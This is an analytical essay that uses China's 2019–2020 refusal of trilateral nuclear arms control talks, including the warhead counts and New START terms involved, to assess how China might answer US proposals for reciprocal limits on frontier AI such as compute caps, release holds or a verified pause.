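# China's refusal of trilateral nuclear arms control talks as a guide to AI offers

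## Arms control terms and the question about AI

Arms control is agreed restraint between rivals on weapons or their use. Examples range from telephone hotlines to numerical limits on warheads. In 2019 and 2020, the United States asked China to join it and Russia in trilateral nuclear talks. China declined on the grounds that its arsenal was far smaller than theirs.

China is now behind in AI too, and American companies and researchers have begun to propose that China and the United States jointly restrain frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Dario Amodei, who runs the US developer Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would "require cooperation with China", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). China refused nuclear talks because it was behind, and it may soon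 be asked to limit AI while it is behind in that field. How is it likely to answer, and how much does the nuclear refusal help predict that?

The first question is how far behind China is, and the answer depends on what one counts. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the White House under President Biden, puts China about eight months behind the United States in AI. He also estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026, which makes the race look much less close. Negotiators have argued for years over the same ambiguity in comparing nuclear arsenals.

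### Counting warheads

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sort warheads by how ready they are. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads lie in central depots and need some preparation before anyone could use them. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the military stockpile, and the total inventory adds retired warheads that still await dismantlement. Their estimates for January 2026 are these:

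| | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | about 34 | 620 | 620 |
| US figure divided by China's | 52 | 6 | 8 |

Kristensen and Korda attach considerable uncertainty to the figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads, which rests partly on US intelligence assessments. The number is low relative to China's stockpile because for decades China kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime.

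New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty to cap their long-range ("strategic") nuclear forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two countries extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

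New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, as the U.S. Department of State explained when the treaty took effect, although a bomber can carry many more. This is partly why SIPRI's deployed figure for the United States is above 1,550. SIPRI counts some 300 weapons stored at bomber bases, as well as about a hundred shorter-range bombs in Europe that the treaty did not cover. The Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*, from 2019, applied these rules to China's arsenal, then about 290 warheads, and arrived at a count of 20, one for each of 20 bombers. The missiles added nothing to the count because their warheads were in storage.

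New START set the same ceiling for both sides, and an equal ceiling may leave the weaker side room to grow. Thomas Countryman, the chairman of the association's board, told Congress in July 2019 that bringing China into the treaty would give Washington an awkward choice between approving a fivefold increase in China's stockpile and cutting American and Russian deployments to China's level. His "fivefold" compares the treaty's ceiling on deployed warheads with China's whole stockpile. If only China's deployed warheads were counted, the permitted increase would have been more than seventyfold. Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said China should consider joining a new treaty if it counted total arsenals.

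A freeze, by contrast, holds each side at its present level and so preserves any existing gap. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, proposes one for the five recognised nuclear powers in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). A freeze at January 2026 stockpiles would leave the United States with 3,700 warheads, Russia with 4,400 and China with 620. China would also give up growth that it is well on the way to achieving. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes China's arsenal as the fastest-growing in the world, though even 1,000 warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present US or Russian stockpile. Fixing one side's inferior position by agreement in this way is usually called lock-in. A freeze need not be so lopsided. In 2019 Kimball's association thought it reasonable to ask China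 to freeze so long as the United States and Russia kept cutting, which would have narrowed the gap.

When China describes its own nuclear policy, it constantly refers to no-first-use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. China's State Council Information Office restated the promise in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) as binding "at any time and under any circumstances". It limits the use of weapons but not their production, and it is hard to check from outside. Storing warheads apart from missiles used to offer some reassurance, since a country that must first fetch its warheads is badly placed to launch a surprise attack. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reported the restated promise alongside a US intelligence claim that China had put intercontinental missiles in a third of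 its new silos. Even if those missiles carried nuclear warheads, China would not have broken its promise, and Kristensen and Korda point out that no public evidence shows that they do.

### Four kinds of commitment

"Arms control" covers commitments that require a state to give up very different things, and much of the disagreement about China comes from confusing them. This section distinguishes four kinds.

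The least demanding step is agreeing to talk. The nuclear example is the trilateral talks, and an AI example is the dialogue that Washington and Beijing scheduled for November 2026, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Talking binds nobody to an outcome. Kimball notes that the five nuclear powers have had a formal forum since 2010 and that it has produced no tangible arms control. But a state that joins talks on reductions partly concedes that its own weapons should be counted.

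Risk-reduction measures lower the chance of an accident or a misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. China and Russia, for example, have agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. The September 2026 summit that produced the dialogue also produced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Earlier that month, the Center for American Progress had called for a similar channel, an "AI red phone", in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). No-first-use is closest to this group because it also does not limit the arsenal.

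A limit is a commitment that stops a state from building, holding, training or releasing something it otherwise could. New START's cap of 1,550 warheads was a limit, and a ban on training any AI model with more than a set amount of computation would be another.

Verification is how each side checks that the other keeps a commitment. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that each protect a single warhead on the way down. The hosts could cover the cones to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them. AI verification would have to do roughly the same thing, confirming one fact about a training run or a data centre without exposing the rest. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by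 Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity. McGuire thinks any US-China agreement on AI safety would be impossible to verify.

Arms control treaties often combine limits with verification, but some set limits without it. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. China has joined it and officially favours adding a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism".

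The claim "China refuses arms control" was correct about trilateral talks in 2019. It was incorrect about risk reduction that year, because China's launch notification agreement with Russia was already in force. By November 2026 it was no longer correct even about trilateral talks, because the leaders of all three countries had agreed in Shenzhen to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It is still correct about a numerical ceiling on Chinese warheads. Beijing's stated position is that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make drastic cuts, and that the other nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

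Outside the nuclear field, China has accepted both limits and verification. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons outright, and by the government's own count it had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial plants. Its record on the nuclear test ban is mixed. It signed the treaty in 1996 and says it observes a moratorium on testing, but it has never ratified the treaty. The accuracy of McGuire's phrase "longstanding refusal to agree to substantive arms control measures with the United States" therefore depends heavily on the words "substantive" and "with the United States".

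### What a reciprocal AI limit would be

A reciprocal AI limit is a limit on frontier AI that one country accepts on condition that the other accepts a matching one. A limit without that condition would be unilateral, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a unilateral halt in September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A US-designed limit is one whose terms Americans draft, specifying what to count, where to set the limit, and who checks compliance. Researchers, not the US government, have written the most detailed drafts so far, which take three main forms.

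**A cap on training compute.** Training compute is the total arithmetic that specialised chips perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute generally produces a more capable model, so compute can stand in for capability, which is much harder to measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. It would also restrict some AI research, because better methods can get more out of the same compute.

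*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight other proposals. Only four specify numbers, and their outright prohibitions start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Where the cap falls in that thousandfold range could change what China is being offered. If it were well above the compute used to train any model so far, both countries could keep scaling up to the same limit, though the one with fewer chips would take longer to reach it. A cap below what both have already trained would stop both at once.

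**A hold on releasing models with a defined dangerous capability.** Each side could train what it liked but would not release any model that, say, gave real help in making a biological weapon. McGuire, despite his doubts, accepts that both countries share an interest in this. The United States has already tried a domestic version. In 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, as the Center for American Progress recounts. The hard parts are defining the capability and choosing who runs the tests. The same terms can also affect the two sides differently. Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run and that no one can recall. The leading US labs mostly keep their weights private and can withdraw a model by switching off access.

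In a **verified pause**, both sides would stop training more capable models for a time, and each could confirm that the other had stopped. This is the strictest version of what people in the 2026 debate call pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic has said it would welcome a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington objects that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies.

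The proposed pause is vague in a way that matters a lot for China. If everyone stops where they are, the pause is a freeze, and the eight-month gap between American and Chinese labs lasts as long as the pause. If everyone stops on reaching a stated level of capability, the pause is an equal ceiling, and Chinese labs may catch up while American ones wait. New START's limit of 800 launchers was meant to prevent "break out", in which one side keeps empty launchers in reserve and loads them the day the treaty ends. Either kind of pause would have the same loophole if it covered training but let each country stockpile chips, and at present the United States could stockpile far more.

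### Three readings of the refusal

People interpret the nuclear episode in three incompatible ways when predicting how China would answer an offer to limit AI. The first is that China sees arms control as a way for stronger powers to protect their lead, and so will refuse limits on AI or sign them and cheat. The second is that China refused the particular terms on offer in 2019 and 2020, and might accept a limit that did not fix it in second place. The third is that AI differs so much from nuclear weapons, in who builds it, what it is for and what it threatens, that the episode is a poor guide to whether China would accept or refuse.

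## The US invitation of 2019 and 2020 and China's refusal

In April 2019 New START had less than two years left to run, and Presidents Trump and Putin could extend it by up to five years just by agreeing to. Trump had called it a "bad deal" and wanted a broader one. White House officials described a treaty that would bring in China and "include all the weapons, all the warheads, all the missiles", according to CNN's *China 'will not participate' in Trump's proposed three-way nuclear talks* (2019). On 3 May Trump said he had already raised the idea with the Chinese during trade talks, and that they "very much would like to be a part of that deal". Three days later Geng Shuang, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said China would "not participate in any negotiation for a trilateral nuclear disarmament agreement".

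China had therefore refused before the United States had proposed anything specific, and neither side moved much for the rest of the year. Navy Times' *Trump upbeat on nuclear talks but lawmakers warn of blow up* (2019) reported that Trump was still optimistic in December, while his officials gave Congress a less clear account. Putin offered that month to extend New START for five years without preconditions. On 19 December the State Department tried a smaller step and invited China to a two-way "strategic security dialogue" like the one it already held with Russia, on subjects such as stockpiles, strategy and crisis stability.

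On 5 March 2020 Trump promised "a bold new trilateral arms control initiative". *Trump Still Wants Multilateral Arms Control* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that a Chinese spokesman turned it down the next day but added that China was "always open to bilateral exchange" on strategic security. China had not yet formally answered the December invitation to such an exchange.

Three days after that refusal, a senior State Department official told reporters that the administration was "cautiously optimistic" about engaging both countries. The U.S. State Department's *Briefing With Senior State Department Official On the New START* (2020) records his reasons. He argued that China should be interested in talks to prevent an arms race, since it said it wanted neither a race nor parity. China also had a launch notification agreement and some inspection arrangements with Russia, which he took as evidence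 that it was willing to accept transparency with at least one country. But when a reporter asked whether a cap on China would apply to warheads or launchers, the official replied, "I don't have that for you today." Another asked whether China would be allowed to build up from about 300 warheads to New START's limit of 1,550. The official said that past agreements offered both symmetrical and asymmetrical models, and would not choose between them.

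### What Washington asked for and what it offered

In April Trump appointed Marshall Billingslea as his special envoy for arms control. Billingslea had spent the previous three years at the Treasury applying financial pressure to foreign governments. He set out the American position on 21 May in a speech and interview at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Morrison, 2020) is the transcript.

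The agreement would bind all three countries and cover every nuclear warhead, including those in storage and Russia's shorter-range weapons, of which the State Department official had counted up to 2,000. Billingslea thought the distinction between "tactical" and "strategic" weapons was artificial, because the use of any nuclear weapon would transform a conflict. He was mostly talking about Russia, but covering all warheads would have changed more for China than for anyone else, because New START's counting rules would have left out nearly all of China's stored warheads.

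Verification would be stricter than under New START. Billingslea complained that the treaty did not oblige Russia to share telemetry, the flight data a missile transmits during a test, on its new systems, and he thought inspectors had to wait too long to reach a site. Stored warheads would be harder to verify than deployed ones. Inspectors can count the re-entry vehicles on a missile, but as Reif and Bugos (2020) point out in *U.S. Modifies Arms Control Aims with Russia*, no arms control agreement had ever limited warheads held in reserve, and Billingslea gave few clues about how a new one would do so. For China, such a limit would presumably have meant letting foreigners check what was in its depots.

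The United States never said how many warheads China could keep. Billingslea wanted China to "reverse its destabilizing nuclear buildup", and he rejected the idea that it should first be allowed to reach American and Russian levels, calling it Cold War logic. This sounds more like a cap near China's existing stockpile than an equal ceiling, but no American official committed to either.

Morrison asked Billingslea what the United States had that China wanted. Billingslea replied that he was "less interested in what China wants" than in what it needed to do. He argued that China already had a duty to negotiate under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose Article VI obliges its members to pursue good-faith talks on ending the arms race. The one benefit he named was status. He said China wished to be seen as a great power, and that there was no better way to achieve this than to sit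 down with the United States and Russia. He did not foresee limits on American missile defences, because Trump had ruled them out. If talks failed and an arms race followed, he said, the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion".

Arms control treaties usually appeal to a state because they restrain the other side. China already had much of that benefit without accepting limits of its own. The State Department official had complained in March that China "has enjoyed having both Moscow and Washington constrained" while it remained free to build. Washington could threaten to end this by letting New START lapse, but a lapse would also have removed the limits on Russia's strategic forces. Andrea Thompson, who had recently held the State Department's senior arms control post, did not expect China to come to the table before the treaty expired. "There's no incentive for them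 to come to the table," she said a week before Billingslea's speech, according to Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S., Russia to Meet on Arms Control*.

### Vienna and the offer to join "the next day"

Billingslea and Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, arranged to meet in Vienna on 22 June. Billingslea announced the meeting on Twitter two weeks beforehand and wrote, "China also invited," according to the South China Morning Post's *China invited to nuclear talks with Russia and US*. China declined within a day. Billingslea urged it to reconsider, tweeting, "Achieving Great Power status requires behaving with Great Power responsibility". On the morning of the talks, he posted a photograph of the negotiating table, with Chinese flags in front of empty seats, and called China "a no-show".

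Fu Cong, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, replied to the display by wishing the Americans luck in extending New START and adding, "Wonder how LOW you can go?" A ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, called it unprofessional and pointed out that the Americans had got the design of the Chinese flag wrong. *No Progress Toward Extending New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2020), which describes the exchange, notes that the administration had still not put forward a concrete proposal for China or said what it would concede.

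Fu said at a press conference in Beijing on 8 July that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States was "ready to come down to the Chinese level". He added, "But actually, we know that that's not going to happen." The Associated Press (2020) reported this as an offer to join if all three countries agreed to parity.

The table shows how large a cut that would have required. It uses SIPRI's estimates for January 2020, as broken down by Kile and Kristensen (2020), with percentages calculated from their totals. The table includes Britain and France because Russia wanted them in any wider negotiation.

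| | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total | Cut needed to reach 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,750 | 2,050 | 2,000 | 5,800 | 94% |
| Russia | 1,570 | 2,745 | 2,060 | 6,375 | 95% |
| China | 0 | 320 | 0 | 320 | none |
| France | 280 | 10 | 0 | 290 | none |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 95 | 0 | 215 | none |

Excluding retired warheads, the United States would still have had to cut its stockpile by 92 percent, from 3,800 warheads to 320, to match China. That would have left it with about as many as France. Even New START's ceiling was nearly five times China's whole stockpile.

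Fu's figures were slightly more favourable to his case. He cited foreign think tanks for a total of 5,800 American warheads, which Zhou (2020), in *Demand for trilateral nuclear talks 'unrealistic'*, gave as 20 times China's total. That ratio matches SIPRI's count of 290 Chinese warheads from a year earlier, while its new count of 320 gives a ratio of 18. The Pentagon's estimate that September was in the low 200s, which would have made the ratio more than 25. China did not publish a number, so everyone relied on outside estimates, all of which put the American arsenal far above China's.

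The State Department replied to Fu the next day that it "welcomes China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations". Zhao said this reminded him of a Chinese phrase for "a bright person who plays dumb". The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* agreed with Zhao in substance that Fu had only restated China's old position. Fu's condition carried no risk for China, since he expected the Americans to reject it. But it did specify a level at which China would join talks, which matters if one thinks China was objecting to the terms.

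### Russia, Britain and France

Billingslea planned to bring China into the talks through Russia. Russia wanted New START extended, so the United States would make the extension depend on progress towards a three-way deal, which would give Russia a reason to press China. Billingslea believed that Russian policy supported his approach. A few years earlier, Ryabkov had said that Russia could not "endlessly negotiate" limits with the United States while other countries built up their forces.

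Russia would not help persuade China to join. Asked on 9 June whether it would be possible to bring China to the table, Ryabkov gave "a flat and straightforward no", The Moscow Times (2020) reported. He was predicting China's response, and he did not object to the American invitation. But he also said Russia would not try to change China's mind, because joining was "a sovereign choice of any country", the Russian news agency TASS reported. Anatoly Antonov, the Russian ambassador in Washington, said in a friendlier tone, "We will not force our Chinese friends."

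Ryabkov most wanted to add Britain and France. DW's *China to skip US-Russian nuclear talks* (2020) reports his reasoning that as Russia and the United States reduce their arsenals, each remaining warhead matters more, and so do other countries' warheads. With 6,000 warheads, Russia could ignore the few hundred held by Britain and France, but with far fewer it could not, particularly as both are American allies. The table supports him on size, since Britain and France together had 505 warheads to China's 320, and France alone had nearly as many as China.

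The United States rejected the suggestion. Billingslea acknowledged that the American "definition of multilateral might be different" from the Russian one, and argued that China's buildup posed a much greater threat than the British and French arsenals did. His position was coherent, since American intelligence expected China's stockpile to at least double within a decade and he did not think Britain or France was in an arms race. But it meant that Washington was asking China to accept limits because its arsenal might become large, and China was refusing because its arsenal was small at the time.

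### The American retreat

By late July Trump had begun to drop the demand. "China right now is a much lesser nuclear power," he told reporters on 30 July, and he suggested settling with Russia first and approaching China together afterwards. Billingslea confirmed the change on 18 August, after another round of talks in Vienna. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Talks* (2020), he said the United States was "not suggesting" an amendment to add China to New START, and he no longer insisted that China take part before Washington would extend the treaty. He now wanted a politically binding framework with Russia that covered all warheads and that China "will be expected to join" later. Zhao repeated China's refusal on 21 August.

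In October the Americans narrowed their request again. They offered to extend New START for a short period if Russia joined them in freezing total warhead stockpiles. The deal did not include China, but Billingslea said that everything in it had to be extendable to China later. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Prospect for Arms Control Deal* listed what the administration had not clarified, including which types of warhead the freeze would cover and how it would be verified.

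The October proposal is the closest Washington came to showing China a set of terms. If China had later joined on the same basis, with each country frozen at its existing level, it would have been held to 320 warheads, against 3,800 for the United States and 4,315 for Russia, based on SIPRI's January figures and not counting warheads awaiting dismantlement. That would have locked China in at about one-twelfth of the US total. The administration might have offered China different terms when the time came, but it never said it would.

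Geng Shuang, by then China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, delivered the harshest refusal of the two years on 12 October, while the freeze was under discussion. He told a General Assembly committee that China would "never" take part in the trilateral negotiation and would not accept "coercion or blackmail". CGTN used the word in its headline, *China will "never" be part of arms control talks* (2020). But "never" was stronger than Chinese policy. In June the ministry had said only that it was "not yet the right timing", and three days after Geng spoke it published an interview in which Fu repeated that China would be ready to join international disarmament talks if the United States came down to China's level.

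Russia rejected the freeze, then said on 20 October that it would accept one for a year if the United States attached no conditions. The United States wanted verification, which Russia regarded as a condition. The two sides had still not resolved this dispute, which no longer concerned China, when Trump lost the November election. In February 2021, soon after Joe Biden took office, they extended New START for the full five years. The extension did not add shorter-range weapons or involve China.

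### The reasons China gave

Chinese officials repeated four arguments throughout, usually several at once.

From the outset, China argued that its nuclear arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Geng said on 6 May 2019 that China's nuclear forces were "not on the same scale" as theirs, as CSIS's *Nuclear Policy News* (2019) recorded. Hua Chunying, another ministry spokesperson, said on 11 June 2020 that China's forces were "not on the same order of magnitude". At the UN that October, Geng said the gap made the request "unfair, unreasonable and infeasible".

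The gap is a good reason to refuse equal percentage cuts or a freeze, but a weaker reason to refuse talks, because an agreement can set different limits for different countries, as the State Department official had pointed out in March. Fu gave part of the argument for refusing talks in October, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Fu Cong Interviewed by the Russian Newspaper Kommersant* (2020). He said that American missile defences, space weapons and possible new missiles near China all threatened the survival of its forces, and so China "has to blur the size of its nuclear power appropriately". An enemy that knows exactly how many warheads a small arsenal holds, and perhaps where they are, has a better chance of destroying them or intercepting those that survive. On this view, the weaker side loses more by opening its depots, even if both sides follow the same rules. This doesn't settle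 whether China's small arsenal was the real reason for its refusal, since the arsenal grew quickly afterwards.

Chinese officials argued that the largest nuclear powers had a duty to cut first. Hua made this case most fully in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on June 11, 2020* (2020). She said the owners of the largest arsenals had "special and primary responsibilities". The United States, she argued, should accept Russia's offer to extend New START and then drastically reduce its stockpile, which would create the conditions for other nuclear states to join. Cui Tiankai, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, told the Aspen Security Forum in August that the two largest powers "should take the lead". Neither said how far the cuts had to go. Fu did, but his figure of about 320 warheads is much more demanding than Hua's "drastically",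 which a reduction to 1,000 might have satisfied.

The Americans replied that the NPT obliged China to negotiate too. In October Billingslea said that China was "perilously close" to violating the treaty, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020). Article VI applies to China as much as to the United States, but it does not require the negotiations to be among the United States, Russia and China.

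Hua also said that staying out of trilateral talks did not make China "absent" from disarmament, since it was working in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva, and in the forum of the five recognised nuclear powers. On 8 July Fu offered to discuss "all issues related to strategic stability and nuclear risk reduction" in the five-power forum. Geng told the UN that China had joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States had rejected, and in his interview Fu also cited China's support for the nuclear test ban and its moratorium on testing.

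Some of what China listed was real. *Nuclear Powers Discuss Arms Control* (Bugos, 2020) reports that Fu led the Chinese delegation to a meeting of the five in London in February 2020, where he called the American request "neither fair nor reasonable". However, the Arms Trade Treaty covers sales of conventional weapons, and a moratorium on testing does not stop a country from making more warheads of a design it has already tested. China was offering discussion and restraint on testing, but nothing on its list would have capped its arsenal.

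Chinese officials portrayed the US invitation as a ploy. Early in 2020 Geng said that Washington was using China as "a pretext to shirk and shift its own nuclear disarmament responsibilities", according to Agence France-Presse's *China says it has 'no intention' of joining arms talks*. On 8 July Fu said that the Americans wanted an excuse to drop New START and every other restriction, which would give them "a free hand" to pursue military superiority, the Associated Press reported. Two days later Zhao spoke of "political tricks rather than sincere, serious proposals", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 10, 2020* (2020).

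### Was the invitation serious?

Many Americans suspected the same thing. In May 2019 CNN quoted Alexandra Bell of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, who thought Washington would raise China only if it had "no intention" of prolonging New START. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, thought including China was a good idea in theory but that China had "no incentive whatsoever to participate". Billingslea's past encouraged the suspicion. Reif and Bugos (2020) recalled in *Trump Appoints Special Arms Control Envoy* that he had advised Senator Jesse Helms, who had fought the ratification of both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban.

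The lack of a written proposal is better evidence than anyone's reputation. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, complained in July 2020 that the Americans had not "put on paper anything" about moving to a multilateral format. Lavrov had his own reasons for saying so, but Reif and Bugos reported the same gap month after month. By August the United States had given Russia detailed proposals for counting all warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Reif and Bugos still found no specific objectives for China.

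The State Department official nevertheless made a serious case for the policy, arguing that any treaty between two of the three countries would be constrained by what each thought it needed against the third. American allies accepted part of this. Jens Stoltenberg, the secretary-general of NATO, agreed in June 2020 "that China should be involved", though he wanted New START extended in the meantime. That September, Sweden's prime minister asked China to join discussions on what would follow the treaty.

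The administration's actions after it stopped insisting on China's immediate participation are evidence against both sides' accounts. If China had been the main obstacle to extending New START, an extension should have followed in August. Instead the Americans asked Russia for new limits and tighter verification, and Billingslea said in September that they would be "extremely happy" to let the treaty expire if they did not get them, according to the Arms Control Association. That supports Fu's suspicion that Washington disliked New START for its own reasons. But in October the administration offered a freeze covering all its warheads, which it had little reason to do if its "real purpose" was to escape all restrictions. Most likely, its officials did want China in a treaty but had not worked out what they would offer in return.

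China's account has a gap too, because it does not cover the invitation of December 2019. The proposed dialogue was bilateral, covered more than arms control, and required no cuts or caps from either country. On 6 March China said it was always open to that kind of exchange. The State Department official heard informally that an answer would come "soon". In their July issue, Reif and Bugos wrote that China had repeatedly refused both trilateral talks and bilateral talks with the United States.

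## The view that China will refuse AI limits or evade them

China refused even a two-way dialogue that required no cuts. The easiest explanation is that Beijing distrusts arms control itself, whatever the terms. Several American writers believe this and expect the same distrust to determine how China responds to proposed AI limits, but they predict different responses. Chris McGuire expects China to reject any limit that would stop it catching up with the United States. Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, expect it to welcome limits and then break them. All three advise Washington against seeking an AI treaty now.

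### McGuire's case for expecting a refusal

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration and later worked on AI at the White House. His article appeared on 10 May 2026, a few days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing.

McGuire thinks Beijing's greatest fear about AI is falling further behind, and that it worries less about terrorists misusing a model. China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and a limit might prevent that. He expects the Chinese government to treat any limit on its AI as a form of arms control, and he says that prominent strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) regard arms control as a "struggle" in which the strongest countries defend the lead they already have. Someone who thinks this way would see an American offer to limit AI as an attempt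 to preserve the American lead.

McGuire also thinks Chinese leaders have had no scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which changed minds in Washington and Moscow. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two superpowers came close to war. According to McGuire, their nuclear negotiations had produced nothing substantive before the crisis, but within nine months of it they had signed a hotline agreement and a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. He concludes that China is "extremely unlikely" to accept meaningful constraints on its ability to close the gap, and that it would probably break any it did accept.

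McGuire's prediction that China will refuse applies to limits on AI, and much less to talks or risk-reduction measures. He says Beijing has long wanted an AI safety dialogue, although he thinks it hopes to get technology out of one, partly because Chinese diplomats complained about export controls at a 2024 meeting. He calls the 2024 US-China agreement to keep decisions on nuclear use in human hands "sensible", but doubts that the two countries would give up AI in any other military field. In the podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (Mallaby and McGuire, 2026), he recalled that Washington had quietly cooperated with the Russians on permissive action links. These are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authority, and rivals can share them without giving up any weapons.

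McGuire sees three ways to change China's answer. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it then kept an agreement. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to do what the Cuban crisis did. Or it could exert "maximum pressure", closing the loopholes through which China buys, rents or smuggles American chips, while holding talks strictly about safety. He considers only the last responsible. He thinks it could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and that China would then fear American AI enough to want at least modest limits on it. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), an interview from that summer, he added that a larger lead would give the United States time to write safety rules at home. With China close behind, he said, any rule that slowed American companies would be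 politically difficult, and Chinese companies would neglect safety to reach the frontier.

The nuclear refusal casts doubt on this plan, because China turned down talks even though its arsenal was about one-eighteenth the size of America's. The plan also complicates McGuire's claim that any agreement reached under present conditions would be impossible to verify. He expects China to comply after a campaign of maximum pressure because it would fear that superior American models would detect violations. By this reasoning, verification is possible in principle but depends on the size of the American lead.

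McGuire's proposed dialogue may also be hard to arrange. He wants to keep export controls off the agenda, but China insists that nuclear issues should not be separated from the wider relationship, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* If China takes the same approach to AI, it will raise chip controls at every meeting.

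The Biden administration had already acted on a version of McGuire's prediction. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the podcast, suggested that in 2022 Washington could have asked China to help keep powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states, instead of restricting its supply of chips. McGuire replied that officials had considered and rejected joint management, partly because they thought China would not cooperate in good faith. "There just was no chance of that," he said. They may have been right, but they chose the chip controls without testing whether China would cooperate. Mallaby had recently visited China and found academics and the heads of AI companies debating how to keep models aligned with human intentions. Those people do not decide treaty policy, so their interest is only weak evidence against McGuire's prediction.

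Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, criticises Americans who believe progress will be possible only if China is desperate. McGuire nearly holds this view, but he wants to keep talking in the meantime.

### Arms control as a struggle

*China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021), a study of how Chinese strategists assessed arms control over a decade, found that many of them saw American proposals as a trap intended to lock in US nuclear superiority, weaken China's deterrent and win the moral high ground. It cites the use of the word "struggle" in the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text. The strategists' suspicion hardened under Trump. Tong Zhao, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, said in The Japan Times (2020) that China saw the trilateral push as "purely insincere,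 hypocritical, and hostile".

This is good evidence for McGuire's account of Chinese attitudes, but it does not show that China must refuse. A country that regards negotiation as a struggle may stay out, but it may also take part and try to win. The strategists whom Hiim and Trøan studied recognised that arms control between the United States and Russia could benefit China by making nuclear war less likely and holding down military spending, but they worried about the pressure on China to join.

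Wu Riqiang, a Chinese security scholar, treats such behaviour as normal statecraft. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, he writes that one purpose of negotiating is to restrict the opponent's forces while preserving one's own, and many of his examples are American. At the start of the strategic arms limitation talks (SALT), the Nixon administration drew up four possible offers. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, favoured a modest one that capped offensive missiles and allowed each country one missile defence site. To protect himself from domestic critics who wanted more disarmament, he suggested first proposing something bolder, such as a ban on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. He attached a demand for on-site inspection because he knew that the Soviet Union would reject it. The Soviets did, and the two sides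 then reached an agreement based on the modest plan.

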